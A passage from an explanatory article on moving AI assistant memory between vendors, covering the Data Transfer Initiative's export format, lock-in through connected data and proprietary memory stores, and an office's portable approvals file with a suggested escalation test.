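The Data Transfer Initiative is developing a standard format for exported conversations. It may matter less than such formats did for older software, because a language model can interpret an unfamiliar layout. The organisation's own *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) suggests that AI services may not need a shared data model to import each other's data.

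Data and software outside the notes tie people to a vendor more strongly than the notes do. With permission, Gemini can draw on a user's Gmail, photos and searches, but pasting a list of memories into another assistant doesn't give it access to that data. Developers face a similar problem with the software around the model. *Agent memory as a file format* criticizes AI companies for building memory systems that work only with their own agent software. Moure and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat forcing customers to use a vendor's own memory store as illegal tying.

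The office avoided most of this by keeping `approvals.md` on its own disk. If the office moves from Claude to another company's model, it can copy the file in seconds, but its developer has to rewrite the code that handled Claude's memory commands and reconnect the new agent to the mailbox and the bank. Someone should then give the new agent a few test bills above and below 10,000 euros to check that it writes to Dana when it should.
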